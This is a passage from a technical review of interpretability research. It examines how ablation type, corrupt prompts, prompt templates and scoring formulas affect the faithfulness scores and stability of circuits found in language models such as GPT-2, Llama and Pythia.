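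The gap between zero and mean ablation should be small in models whose average activations are already near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this. It compared the drops in accuracy from zero and mean ablation of the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical rules. The correlation between the two was 0.988 to 0.999 for five models with average activations near zero, but only 0.541 for GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero.

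Li and Subramani also found close agreement in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. In their main setting, the accuracy drops from zeroing component circuits had a correlation of 0.97 with the drops from mean-ablating them. So the choice between zeros and means may matter more in GPT-2, the model used in most of the classic circuit studies, than in many newer models. However, both studies ablated the important units, while a faithfulness test usually ablates everything else, which is a much larger intervention. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) ablated everything outside the circuit and found that maintaining performance took more components with zeros than with means.

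Similar results with zeros and means are also weak evidence that corrupt prompts will give the same result. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all three in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and found that activations from corrupt prompts lowered accuracy the most. The researchers expected this, because those activations push the model towards a wrong answer.

### Which corrupt prompt?

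Even if two papers use resample ablation, their corrupt prompts may remove different information. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt. The clean prompt in the table has the names "John and Mary … John", so the answer is "Mary".

| Corrupt prompt | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| John and Mary … Mary | the right answer and its position in the sentence |
| Mary and John … Mary | the right answer, but not its position |
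| John and Mary … Alice | whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all of these |

A component that only detects repetition behaves much the same on the clean prompt and the first two corrupt prompts. Leaving it out of the circuit would therefore lower the faithfulness score little with those prompts, but could lower it a lot with the last two. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes when looking for components, and broad ones when confirming a finished circuit so that the test varies everything the circuit is supposed to compute.

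The IOI circuit has four induction heads, which help it detect the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that with ABC prompts, one of these heads has the second-largest effect of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but when the corrupt prompt only swaps the two names, none of the four ranks in the top 26.

The choice of corrupt prompts also affects how much the direction of patching matters. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating them and by the recovery from restoring them gave a correlation of 0.919 with swapped names, but only 0.509 with ABC prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that interactions must be small when the clean and corrupt activations are close together, which explains why swapping names, the smaller change, gives more consistent rankings. However, patching with swapped names missed the induction heads.

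Mueller and colleagues' benchmark pairs each clean prompt with a fixed corrupt prompt, which, as Arad and colleagues note, keeps the evaluation consistent. Its entries can therefore be compared with each other, but not with Wang and colleagues' 87%, because the corrupt prompts differ. The IOI corruption that Li and Subramani take from the benchmark swaps the roles of the two names, while Wang and colleagues' ABC prompts repeat no name.

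### How many prompts, and how much noise?

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts averaged for mean ablation. A likely reason is that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of their particular names. With a single prompt, mean ablation is the same as resample ablation. With n independent prompts, the typical size of the leftover signal is 1/√n of its single-prompt size. Wang and colleagues used around seven prompts per template, which would leave about 38%, whereas 100 per template would leave 10%.

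Results can also depend on whether the average is specific to a token position. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using either a general average or a separate average for each position. On Greater-Than, the circuit's answer differed from the model's on 19% of prompts with the general average and 41% with the position-specific one. On IOI, the figures were 72% and 82%, and on subject-verb agreement both were 73%. The searches produced different circuits, so these gaps don't show how much switching averages would change the score of one fixed circuit.

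Random noise requires no second set of prompts, but researchers have to choose its strength. Méloux and colleagues added noise to the token representations in GPT-2 small at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5, searched for circuits at each strength, and measured how much the circuits overlapped. Relative to its average, the overlap varied most at a strength of about 0.2.

This could be a transition zone between very weak noise, which hardly affects the model, and very strong noise, which always disrupts it. Within that zone, the result may depend on the particular prompt and noise. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that the model can still answer correctly under noise only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing a range of noise strengths, which would show whether a circuit is specific to one of them.

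### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude from the X-Proportion example that "the ablation partly determines the task." A set of prompts alone can't determine which circuit is optimal, because someone must also decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, cites Miller and colleagues for the point that the corrupt prompt essentially defines the task.

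Taken too far, this argument could excuse any poor score. If a circuit did badly under one ablation, researchers could say that the ablation tested the wrong task and switch to one that gave a better result. The argument works only when the two ablations remove different information and the researchers can say which information their circuit is meant to handle. Both conditions hold for the extra edge in X-Proportion, and they also hold for the choice between IOI corruptions, since a circuit for choosing between two names needn't explain how the model detects that one of them is repeated.

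Many of the other differences don't fit this description. Averaging over 100 prompts instead of seven gives a better estimate of the same average but doesn't change the task. A neuron that signals "false" more strongly after zeroing than it ever does on a false statement isn't performing a different version of the task either. Méloux and colleagues correctly say that changing the noise strength changes the experimental question, but few researchers would present a circuit as specific to one noise strength, such as 0.2.

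Stating which ablation was used also isn't enough to make a high score meaningful. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested sets of attention heads in Llama models under zero ablation. In the 3B model, keeping only a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" gave the highest faithfulness on several languages, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The researchers suggest that such scores can reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads.

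Li and Janson's optimal ablation identifies a single best replacement for a given set of prompts, but researchers still have to choose the set, so the method doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues. It can reduce the side effects of removing information, but it doesn't determine which information a circuit should have to supply.

The right ablation for the sports circuit depends on the claim being tested. Google DeepMind wanted to locate where the model recalls an athlete's sport, not to find every component involved, so Miller and colleagues don't think the 0% score refutes the original hypothesis. Mean ablation would be the right test of a claim that the circuit can name the sport when the rest of the model provides no information about it. Resample ablation would be a fair test of a claim that the rest of the model has little influence on the answer, and a score of 0% would be strong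 evidence against that claim.

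## Does a score carry over to other prompts for the same task?

A circuit's faithfulness score can change a lot when the clean prompts have a different sentence structure, even if the circuit, metric and type of ablation stay the same. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers typically study a circuit only on the prompt format they used to find it. The test prompts may contain new names but keep the same sentence structure.

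### Two name orders in one average

The IOI circuit's 87% is an average over two name orders. The right answer is the first name mentioned in ABBA prompts and the second in BABA prompts. Miller and colleagues scored the two orders separately, using mean ablation of heads at the specified token positions, and BABA prompts got systematically higher scores. The published percentage therefore depends partly on the mix of name orders. For example, if the circuit recovered 95% on BABA prompts and 79% on ABBA prompts (invented figures), an even mix would give 87%, and a set with three BABA prompts for every ABBA prompt would give 91%.

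Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, report a much larger gap for another IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which they found by ablating each edge in turn on prompts in both orders. The circuit scored 0.95 on BABA prompts, 0.57 on ABBA prompts, and 0.94 on a test set containing both.

An equally weighted average of 0.95 and 0.57 would be 0.76, so the ABBA prompts hardly affect the pooled score. The normalization may be the reason, because it gives more weight to the name order with the larger gap between the full model and the empty circuit. If GPT-2 tends to favour the first name when no name repeats, the empty circuit already leans towards the right answer on ABBA prompts, which makes their gap smaller. A test set with few ABBA prompts would have the same effect on the pooled score.

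Some circuits score lower on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. A circuit that Rai and colleagues found using only ABBA prompts scored 0.87 on ABBA and 0.54 on BABA. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found using both types of prompt scored 1.09 on ABBA and 0.93 on BABA.

### Seven versions of IOI

These scores come from a larger experiment on how well circuits transfer between versions of a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 sets of prompts for four tasks: seven for IOI, 17 for entity binding (recalling which object is in which box), five for addition and three for completing a repeated sequence. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and left out tasks that a model did badly on.

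For each set, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts and kept 5% of the model's edges. They then tested the circuit on 200 held-out prompts from the same set and on prompts from other sets for the same task. They scored it by normalized logit difference, with replacement activations from corrupt prompts. They mainly searched with EAP-IG, but also tried EAP and, for IOI in GPT-2, ablating every edge in turn.

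Three of the IOI sets are ABBA, BABA and a mixture of the two. The other four change more of the prompt:

- "Filler" adds a sentence that mentions the right answer again, such as "Mary was talking on the phone".
- "Passive" asks who John was given a drink by.
- "Three people" has two of them acting together, so the third is the answer.
- "Letters" replaces the names with labels such as "Person X".

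The table shows the EAP-IG results for GPT-2 small. Each row is a circuit and each column is a set of test prompts. Bold marks a circuit's score on its own kind of prompt.

| Found on | Both orders | ABBA | BABA | Three people | Filler | Passive | Letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both orders | **0.73** | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| ABBA | 0.53 | **0.59** | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
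| BABA | 0.85 | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Three people | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.68 | **0.56** | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Filler | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.37 | **0.56** | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Passive | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.37 | **0.52** | 0.58 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.59 | **0.83** |

Rai and colleagues compare scores within a column rather than along a row, because the full model and the empty circuit also behave differently when the prompts change. Within a column, every circuit has the same prompts and the same zero point. On three-person prompts, the circuit found on both orders scores 0.42, which is 0.14 below the circuit found on three-person prompts (0.56). Along the row, the loss is 0.31, since the circuit found on both orders scores 0.73 on its own prompts.

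A circuit found on one kind of prompt can also score higher than the circuit found on the prompts being tested. The BABA circuit does this in four of the other six columns, including filler, where it scores 0.89 compared with 0.56 for the filler circuit.

In Llama, the circuits do better on their own prompts, so failures to transfer are easier to interpret. The circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts scores 0.90 on those prompts but only 0.57 on three-person prompts, while the three-person circuit scores 0.98 on both. Between names and letters, scores drop less, but they drop in both directions. The name circuit scores 0.78 on letters, where the letter circuit scores 0.92, and the letter circuit scores 0.79 on names, where the name circuit scores 0.90.

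### How often do circuits transfer?

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of prompt sets, counting each model separately. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit from the other set scored lower than the test set's own circuit by more than a noise threshold. To set the threshold, they repeatedly drew two random resamples of a test set and measured how far apart the same circuit's scores were on the two. The median threshold was 5.6 percentage points.

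| Task | Both directions succeed | One succeeds | Neither succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the entity-binding failures depend on which object the prompt asks about. In one test, the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.80 on those questions, 0.68 to 0.89 on the next six objects, and only 0.27 on the last. The circuit for the last object scored 0.93 there. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own questions, but its table gives 0.80.)

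The counts measure whether one circuit scores lower than another, which isn't quite the same as whether it is less faithful. In Qwen, the circuit found on lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, where the native circuit scored 1.11. This counts as a successful transfer, although 1.98 is almost twice the full model's normalized score.

The opposite error affects one of the seven pairs in the last column. On questions about the third of eight objects, the native circuit in Qwen scored 1.08 and the circuit for the last object scored 0.96. The second score is closer to 1 but counts as a failure. Measuring each score's distance from 1 would avoid both errors.

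### Poor transfer or a poor circuit?

A low score on new prompts is evidence of poor transfer only if the circuit scored well on its own prompts. With EAP-IG, all 69 scores on a circuit's own prompts were above 0.3, and the median was 0.90. With EAP, 17 of 59 were below 0.3, including four that were zero or negative. Six of the seven EAP circuits for IOI in GPT-2 scored below 0.3 on their own prompts, and the three-person circuit scored −0.85.

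Weak circuits can make transfer look better or worse than it is. In Llama, the EAP circuit for filler prompts scored 0.02 on its own prompts and 0.01 on both two-person and three-person prompts. The score barely drops only because the circuit recovers almost nothing on any set. The EAP-IG circuit for filler prompts scored 0.98, 0.92 and 0.73 on the same three sets, so EAP's low scores come mostly from which 5% of edges it chose. Rai and colleagues say that differences between such weak circuits shouldn't count as evidence about the model's mechanisms.

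A good score on mixed prompts can be misleading too, because one circuit may combine parts that the model uses for different prompts. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing whole tasks. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mix of the two, with the same number of edges, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. However, when they used EAP to find a circuit on the same mixture, it scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

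### When the ablation gives away the answer

Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for two sets of prompts. But the score can change greatly even when the model keeps using the same heads.

The 26-head IOI circuit is thought to work by discarding any repeated name and outputting the one that remains. Nainani and colleagues tested it on prompts where this algorithm should fail. Their DoubleIO prompts insert a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names repeat. TripleIO prompts mention Mary once more. GPT-2 small still ranks "Mary" above "John" on about 89% of DoubleIO prompts.

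They used 200 prompts of each kind and mean ablation. The score is the plain ratio of logit differences.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Score | Score after adding edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% | 77% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% | 79% |

The smaller denominator explains only part of the increase. The gap between the circuit and the full model also grows, from 0.37 on ordinary prompts to 1.95 on TripleIO. The repeated mentions of Mary lower the full model's confidence in the answer but hardly affect the circuit.

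This happens because the ablation removes the information that makes the problem hard, namely that Mary is repeated too. The original circuit description includes paths from John's second mention to the heads that detect repetition. Ordinary IOI prompts mention Mary only once, so the circuit has no path from a second mention of her, and the experimenter ablates that path. The heads then receive a signal that John is repeated but not that Mary is. In the full model, one head that steers later heads away from the repeated name divides its attention about equally between the two second mentions, but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to John's as to Mary's.

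Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts. The new circuits had the same 26 heads and all 110 original edges, plus 10 new edges for each extra mention of Mary. On TripleIO, the result went from 1.95 too high to 0.25 too low. On DoubleIO, it improved only slightly, from 0.60 too high to 0.50 too low.

They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, which is fair if that means the model reuses the circuit's heads. But the original circuit's faithfulness score doesn't carry over to the other prompts, and a score of 259% is weak evidence that the model has switched to a different mechanism.

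Rai and colleagues' filler prompts have the same structure as DoubleIO, but none of the seven GPT-2 circuits in the table above scored over 0.89 on them. Two differences in method could explain this. Their circuits keep an edge at every token position, so the heads that detect repetition can also respond to Mary's second mention. And their corrupt prompts replace only John's second mention, so the ablated edges can still carry the information that Mary is repeated.

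### Looking for the worst prompts

A high average can hide a group of prompts on which the circuit fails. If a circuit scores 97% on nine tenths of the prompts and zero on the rest, its average is about 87%. With a ratio of means, the failing prompts have even less influence if the full model's preference is weak on them. The percentage for a single prompt can be extreme because the full model's result, which it is divided by, is small. A metric that doesn't divide by that result is therefore better for finding failures.

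uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, used KL divergence to look for the worst cases of the IOI, docstring and Greater-Than circuits. They ablated edges with activations from corrupt prompts and sampled a million pairs of clean and corrupt prompts for each task. In one test, the pairs matched as in the original datasets, so an IOI pair had the same place and object. In the other, they combined any clean prompt with any corrupt prompt.

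| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: worst | Any pair: mean | Any pair: worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The worst matched IOI pair is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In all ten of the bad matched cases the paper lists, the full model gives the right name and the circuit repeats the wrong one. In one, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top answer is "Stephen" and the circuit's is "Jacob".

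In eight of the ten worst unmatched IOI failures, by contrast, the circuit's top token is "them" rather than a name. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the unmatched test by arguing that the described mechanism doesn't depend on the place or object. The test is reasonable if the circuit is supposed to explain the whole output, but less so if the circuit only has to choose between two names, because the ablation also changes other parts of the sentence.

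They also looked for what the bad prompts had in common. For IOI, the highest divergences were especially large when the object was a kiss or a necklace, and they suggest that romantic contexts may activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The evidence is thin because the dataset has only eight objects, four of the ten worst unmatched pairs involve a basketball, and the comparison by object covers only the most extreme 0.1% of cases. They haven't found a mechanism that explains the pattern.

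For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst unmatched pairs use the same corrupt prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The replacement activations seem to push the circuit towards that word, so a bad score can come from the corrupt prompt as much as from the clean one. The Greater-Than circuit did best. Even in its worst matched cases, its top answer was a valid year. For example, for sanctions that began in 1520, the circuit chose 21 and the full model chose 30.

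The largest divergence in a sample depends on how many prompts researchers try, so a high percentile is easier to compare. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% chance that the sixth-highest divergence is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. But this guarantee covers only prompts drawn in the same way. Their IOI examples all have the ABBA order, so the results may not hold for BABA prompts or a new template.

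### Held-out names and held-out templates

Testing a circuit on new names in an old template shows whether it depends on the particular names used in the search. Most other things stay the same, including the order of the names, the number of people and the distance between mentions. A circuit that relies on any of these can still get a high score.

Testing a circuit on a held-out template can reveal a drop in score that held-out prompts of the original kind do not. The circuit found in Llama on two-person prompts scored 0.90 on held-out prompts of the same kind, but 0.57 on prompts with three people. The IOI algorithm should work for three people too, since it discards every repeated name. The low score is therefore evidence against the claim that the circuit carries out the whole algorithm, but not against a claim about two-person prompts only.

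Applying a circuit to a new template can also require decisions that the original circuit description doesn't cover. DoubleIO adds a second mention of Mary, so researchers have to decide whether the circuit includes the paths from it. The score was 129% without those paths and 77% with them. Both tests used the same 26 heads, so researchers who report a score on a new template need to explain how they applied the old circuit to it.

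One way to make circuits depend less on wording is to use several wordings in the search. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote five paraphrases of each of 100 examples per task and averaged the gradients over them. They then ranked attention heads and MLP weights by their contribution to the main patterns in those averages. The search needs no corrupt prompts, though the evaluation still uses them.

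In GPT-2 small, the ranking did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG on the six tasks in the main comparison. For IOI, its top ten heads and EAP-IG's all belonged to the hand-found circuit. This comparison tests how well a method ranks heads, not whether paraphrasing makes a circuit's score more stable. Testing that would require fixing the circuit and scoring it on wordings left out of the search.

If the model does process some wordings differently, averaging can also hide those differences. Rai and colleagues instead group prompts by which edges seem to matter for them, then search for a circuit in each group. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this mostly separated the two kinds of prompt, although the researchers had to supply the number of groups. In four of the seven, the new circuits clearly worked on different kinds of prompt, compared with two when they grouped prompts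 at random. For the other pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

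## Do these choices also change which circuit is found?

Algorithms that search for circuits use a set of prompts, an output metric and a type of ablation, just as faithfulness tests do. Changing any of these can therefore change which edges the search returns, as well as how well they score. Researchers usually compare the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

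The index can be lower than one might expect. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 score 72/128, or 0.56. The index also depends on circuit size. A circuit of 100 edges scores only 0.5 against a circuit of 200 that contains it. Two random circuits score about 0.18 if each has 30% of the model's edges, but only 0.015 if each has 3%.

### New samples, paraphrases and settings

Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits with EAP-IG many times, each time using a bootstrap sample of the original prompts (a random sample with repeats allowed), newly generated prompts, or paraphrases of the originals. They averaged the results across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

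| What changed between searches | Mean Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The difference between the first two rows is surprising. Two bootstrap samples come from the same prompts, so their circuits should differ about as much as circuits from two new datasets of that size. But Llama-3.2-1B's circuits for IOI disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts after bootstrapping and on 15% of newly generated ones, which is far too large a difference to come from resampling alone. The prompts themselves probably differed. The study used both an existing dataset and a generator for IOI, and bootstrapping presumably drew on the existing dataset.

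The paraphrase average also leaves out subject-verb agreement, because the researchers didn't paraphrase that task. On the five combinations of model and task that all three rows share, the first two averages fall to 0.43 and 0.75. This is partly because GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement, which was a single edge in most settings, had an overlap of 1.00.

Circuits can be this small because the search starts with the 30 highest-scoring edges and adds more only until some path connects the input to the output. It doesn't check whether the resulting circuit can do the task.

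This affects the study's most striking result, that different settings can produce almost entirely different circuits. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging method and replacement activations on the instruction-tuned Llama, and compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.086 for Greater-Than and 0.071 for IOI. We can infer from the circuit sizes that the two Greater-Than circuits had 10 and 28 edges, with 3 in common, and the two IOI circuits had 9 and 6 edges, with 1 in common.

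But none of these IOI circuits work. With replacement activations from corrupt prompts, five different circuits all disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts and had the same KL divergence to two digits. If the choice of edges makes no difference to the output, the output is probably close to what the model would produce with everything ablated. The result shows that the search is unstable in this model, but it can't show that the model has several working IOI circuits.

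High overlap isn't evidence of a good circuit either. When Méloux and colleagues replaced corrupt prompts with random noise, strong noise made the circuits they found in GPT-2 small more stable, but those circuits performed poorly.

### A more stable way to score edges

Some of the variation comes from the scoring formula. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's activation, Δa, by the gradient g averaged over K steps from the corrupt prompt to the clean one. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), which multiplies the change within each step by the gradient at that step and then adds up the results:

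EAP-IG score = Δa × (1/K) Σ gₖ

CEAP score = Σ gₖ × Δaₖ

The difference matters when an activation changes most at the point where the output is least sensitive to it. This example, adapted from their proof, has two edges that contribute separately to the output, and three steps:

| Step | Change in A | Gradient for A | Change in B | Gradient for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
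| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Edge A contributes 0.67 and edge B contributes 1, and CEAP gives them these same scores. EAP-IG gives A a score of 5/3 × 2/3, or 1.11, and B a score of 1, so it ranks the less important edge first. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions. This guarantee doesn't hold in a real model, because the contributions interact and ablating the edges outside the circuit changes the activations that the scores were based on.

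CEAP was tested on subject-verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. Four samples of 1,000 prompts were drawn from a pool of about 10,000, and the six pairs of resulting circuits were compared separately for each template. The CEAP circuits overlapped about as much as the EAP-IG circuits or more, but they weren't consistently more faithful. CEAP's main advantage is therefore that a second researcher with a new sample is more likely to find the same edges.

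### Different templates, different circuits

A better formula can't remove variation that comes from the model itself. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, written from various templates. They chose a circuit size at which average unfaithfulness was below 0.2 and compared every pair of circuits.

The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Noise from using single prompts can't easily explain this, because it would also have lowered the overlap within each group. The researchers also found template-dependent circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

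The templates may be less alike than the task's name suggests. After "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb must agree with "senators", seven words back. In "The teachers the parent likes", the verb "likes" must agree with "parent", the word just before it. An attention head must carry the noun's number forward in the first case but not in the second, so at least some edges should differ. This could be what separates the two groups.

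Wu and colleagues swapped the circuits for these two prompts. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164, an overlap of 0.126. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 17 edges. The metric was the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The senators like to watch …" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
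| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The senators circuit made the model prefer the wrong verb forms on the teachers prompt, but the teachers circuit kept 73% of the full model's preference on the senators prompt. This one pair shows that a transferred circuit can reverse the model's answer, but not how often that happens.

Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can express a task in unlimited templates. This doesn't necessarily follow, since a few circuits might cover most of the task if many templates share them, as in the two groups here.

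The overlap between templates can also be well above zero. The researchers tested small models trained on Python code, including some trained to have very few nonzero weights, which they hoped might use the same circuit for every template. On a task about closing quotation marks, circuits from different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 to 0.34 in the sparse models and about 0.37 in the ordinary ones. The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates, but in both kinds of model the circuits overlapped far more than random ones.

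### Why do paraphrases look so stable in one study?

The near-zero overlap between templates seems to conflict with the average overlap of 0.799 for paraphrases. Paraphrasing had the highest average overlap of the three changes in the earlier study, yet Wu and colleagues cite that study as evidence that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits.

Averaging could explain much of the conflict. Méloux and colleagues searched for one circuit per dataset. If each paraphrased dataset contained a similar mixture of wordings, the average edge scores would also be similar, even if the model used a different circuit for each wording. Wu and colleagues compared single prompts, where nothing is averaged out.

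The two studies also differ in what they tested. The example with almost no overlap is subject-verb agreement, the task missing from the paraphrase results. A paraphrase might also keep the relevant grammar, whereas some of the agreement templates change which noun controls the verb. Researchers could settle the question by using a single wording within each dataset and comparing circuits between datasets. Rai and colleagues did something similar by testing circuits on other versions of a task, and many of their circuits lost faithfulness.

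### Do different edges mean different mechanisms?

Two circuits can have different edges and still do the same thing. Suppose a model sends the same information along edges A and B, either edge is enough, and ACDC tests A first. If removing A raises the KL divergence by slightly less than the threshold, ACDC deletes A and then has to keep B. On a slightly different set of prompts, removing A might raise the divergence by slightly more than the threshold, so ACDC keeps A and can delete B, even though the model still does the task the same way.

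*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether this happens, using the copying task described earlier, in which a model has to repeat a random word that followed the same five words before. The rule is the same for all inputs, which differ only in how common their words are in the model's training text.

The researchers chose four word-frequency bands, each covering about a 3.5-fold range. Each band had 703 lowercase words and the same distribution of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, they made three independent datasets of 1,500 prompts and ran ACDC on each dataset with five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They chose one ACDC threshold per model using only the control condition, so differences between bands couldn't come from tuning the threshold to each band.

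To see what the differing edges do, the researchers started with the edges shared by all five conditions. They then added edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
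| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

In the 1.4B model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of only 0.37, but two searches within the same band overlapped by only 0.39. The gap between cross-band and within-band overlap is statistically reliable in every model, but it never exceeds 0.032. Most of the variation therefore comes from rerunning the search on new data, so the low overlap between bands is not by itself good evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

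That variation barely affected performance. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three searches. But when the researchers tested circuits on prompts from another dataset for the same band, each model's accuracy was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its usual level.

The last column is the study's main evidence that the differing edges aren't specialized, but it may not show quite what the paper says it does. The paper says the added edges are those found in only one condition, and it also reports that such edges contribute almost nothing. Yet in all five models, the added edges raise accuracy on a band's own prompts by the whole difference between the shared edges and the full circuit. The simplest explanation is that the researchers added back the rest of the band's circuit, including edges it shares with two or three other conditions. If so, the result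 still shows that whole circuits transfer well between bands, but it is weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band.

In every model except the smallest, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges shared by all five and the full circuits. This supports the idea of a common mechanism.

In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare words. The circuits for rare words were also larger, which the researchers think explains the difference. Averaging over all bands is a fair way to allow for this, because a circuit's size or a band's difficulty doesn't affect the average difference between own-band and other-band accuracy.

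### How strong is the evidence against specialization?

After averaging, an own-band advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy remains, and it is statistically significant in all five models. The smallest advantage the test had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so the test could easily have missed a much smaller one.

The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to resample ablation, because it disappeared when they used zeros and was no longer significant when they used means. These checks are less convincing than they sound:

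- With zero ablation, the added edges raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point in the three largest models, on any band. There was almost no gain to compare. The 160M model gives the only clear support, with a gain of 0.127 on both its own band and the others.
- With mean ablation, the estimated advantage was larger in the three largest models, at 0.05 to 0.07, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 under resample ablation. It wasn't significant because the results were noisier. That leaves room for a larger specialization than the main test found.

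The paper similarly warns that, in its own smaller replication, a result can be significant with one ablation and not with another even when the two ablations' results don't really differ.

Another test swapped the residual stream at the last token position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band. But these results are for the layer where swapping worked best, which was among or near the last layers. By then, the model has mostly computed its answer, and the swap transfers that answer regardless of how the model computed it. The test would therefore probably have given a similar result even if the bands used different mechanisms.

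The positive control is more persuasive. To test whether their method would detect two mechanisms if there were two, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a table of word pairs it had memorized in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not recall from the table, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

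For those six models, ACDC circuits overlapped by 0.79 on average when they were for the same rule and by 0.21 when they were for different rules, close to the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a ratio of −6% instead of 81% to 97%. The method can therefore detect a complete split between attention heads and MLP blocks. The difference between rare and common words might be much subtler, and the control doesn't show that the method would detect it.

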